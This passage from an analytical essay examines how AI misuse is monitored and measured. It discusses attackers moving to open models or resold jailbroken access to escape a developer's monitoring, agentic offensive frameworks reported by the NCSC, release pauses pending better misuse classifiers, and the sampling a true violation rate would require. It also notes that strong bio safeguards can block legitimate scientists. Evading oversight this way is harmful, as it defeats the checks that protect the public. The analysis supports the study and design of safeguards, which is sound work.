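### Attackers with other suppliers

A developer's records also leave out attackers who use someone else's model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the company's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces now sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

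In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out attacks and that were often written for red-teaming. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine these programs with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. They exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

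A ban has limited effect when an attacker can get access another way. If the attacker moves from a monitored service to an open model, the service records fewer violations, but the harm continues elsewhere. If the attacker buys resold access, the developer may ban the reseller's account and soon find the same person using another one.

The NCSC's evidence also has gaps. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, so recorded attacks could fall while actual attacks rose. Investigators also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the security company could prove AI use only because the attacker had left the development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security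 company can show.

The timing of the rise in attacks is fairly clear. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of software patches since June. Two months later, the NCSC saw a marked rise. The size of the rise is unclear because neither account gives a number of attacks.

### Holding a model back

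A developer can also respond to misuse by holding back its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it can improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

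This is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although Johnson treats the two as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and that no security incident prompted it.

Withholding a model prevents both misuse and benefit, as setting the content filter to 0 would. An online learner improves by making mistakes, whereas Anthropic paused releases because its classifiers did not meet its own standard. Stopping first is better when the harm is irreversible, but a pause does nothing about older models or other suppliers, and the quoted passage does not specify how low the classifiers' failure rate must be before releases resume.

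Less drastic restrictions also have drawbacks. An Associated Press report carried by WDBO describes stronger safeguards in Anthropic's latest models against biological research that could also be used to make weapons. Such safeguards can hinder legitimate scientists, and an incident report would not show this.

Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents and to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports both requirements. He also supports giving the government power to block releases, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Measured violation rates would give those judgements a firmer basis.

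### What it would take to compute a violation rate

None of the records described above would let an outsider compute a violation rate over time. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database would not either, because they depend heavily on press coverage and do not count failed attempts. Mandatory disclosure of serious incidents would make the list of known failures more complete, but it would not show how many attempts were made or how many failures went undetected.

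Even the trend in a list of incidents can be badly wrong. In an invented example, a developer detects 5% of successful attacks in the first year and 25% in the second.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts so far | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Successful attacks so far | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful attacks on record | 500 | 3,000 |

Successful attacks doubled while attempts quadrupled, which matches the target √T growth rate in the theorems. Because detection also improved, the public record shows a sixfold increase in successful attacks, and the system appears to be getting worse. If detection had deteriorated, a failing system could have appeared to improve.

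A developer could estimate the true number of serious violations by having independent reviewers check a random sample of all conversations, including those that no filter flagged. If 10 conversations in a million contain a serious violation, reviewing 10,000 a day for 30 days would turn up about three. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 2 to 29 per million, too wide to show a trend. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per million would take roughly 2.4 million reviews in each period.

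Only automated reviewers could handle that many conversations, and they would have to be extremely accurate. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms per million conversations, ten times the number of real violations, so people would have to check the flagged conversations. The developer would also need to plant known violations and measure how many the reviewer catches, to estimate how many real ones it misses.

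The developer could save effort by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and dividing each count by its sampling rate, as in the random audits of false cost reports. It would still have to sample some ordinary-looking conversations, because a skilled attacker's may be among them.

A rate per conversation can also mislead. If ordinary use doubles while the number of successful attacks stays the same, the rate halves although the system is no safer. To judge whether the system has become safer, an outsider would need an estimate of all attack attempts, including failed ones, along with a fixed definition of harm and the date of every change to the model or its filters. Resold accounts make attempts harder to attribute, but a developer could still count the attempts without knowing who made them.

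The GPT-4o update would be easier to measure after the fact. OpenAI could run a random sample of that week's prompts through the withdrawn version and the one before it, then have independent reviewers compare the answers. This works because the users were not adapting to defeat the model. With an adaptive attacker, replaying old prompts shows how another filter would have handled them but not what the attacker would have tried next, so even complete logs would not be enough to compute policy regret.
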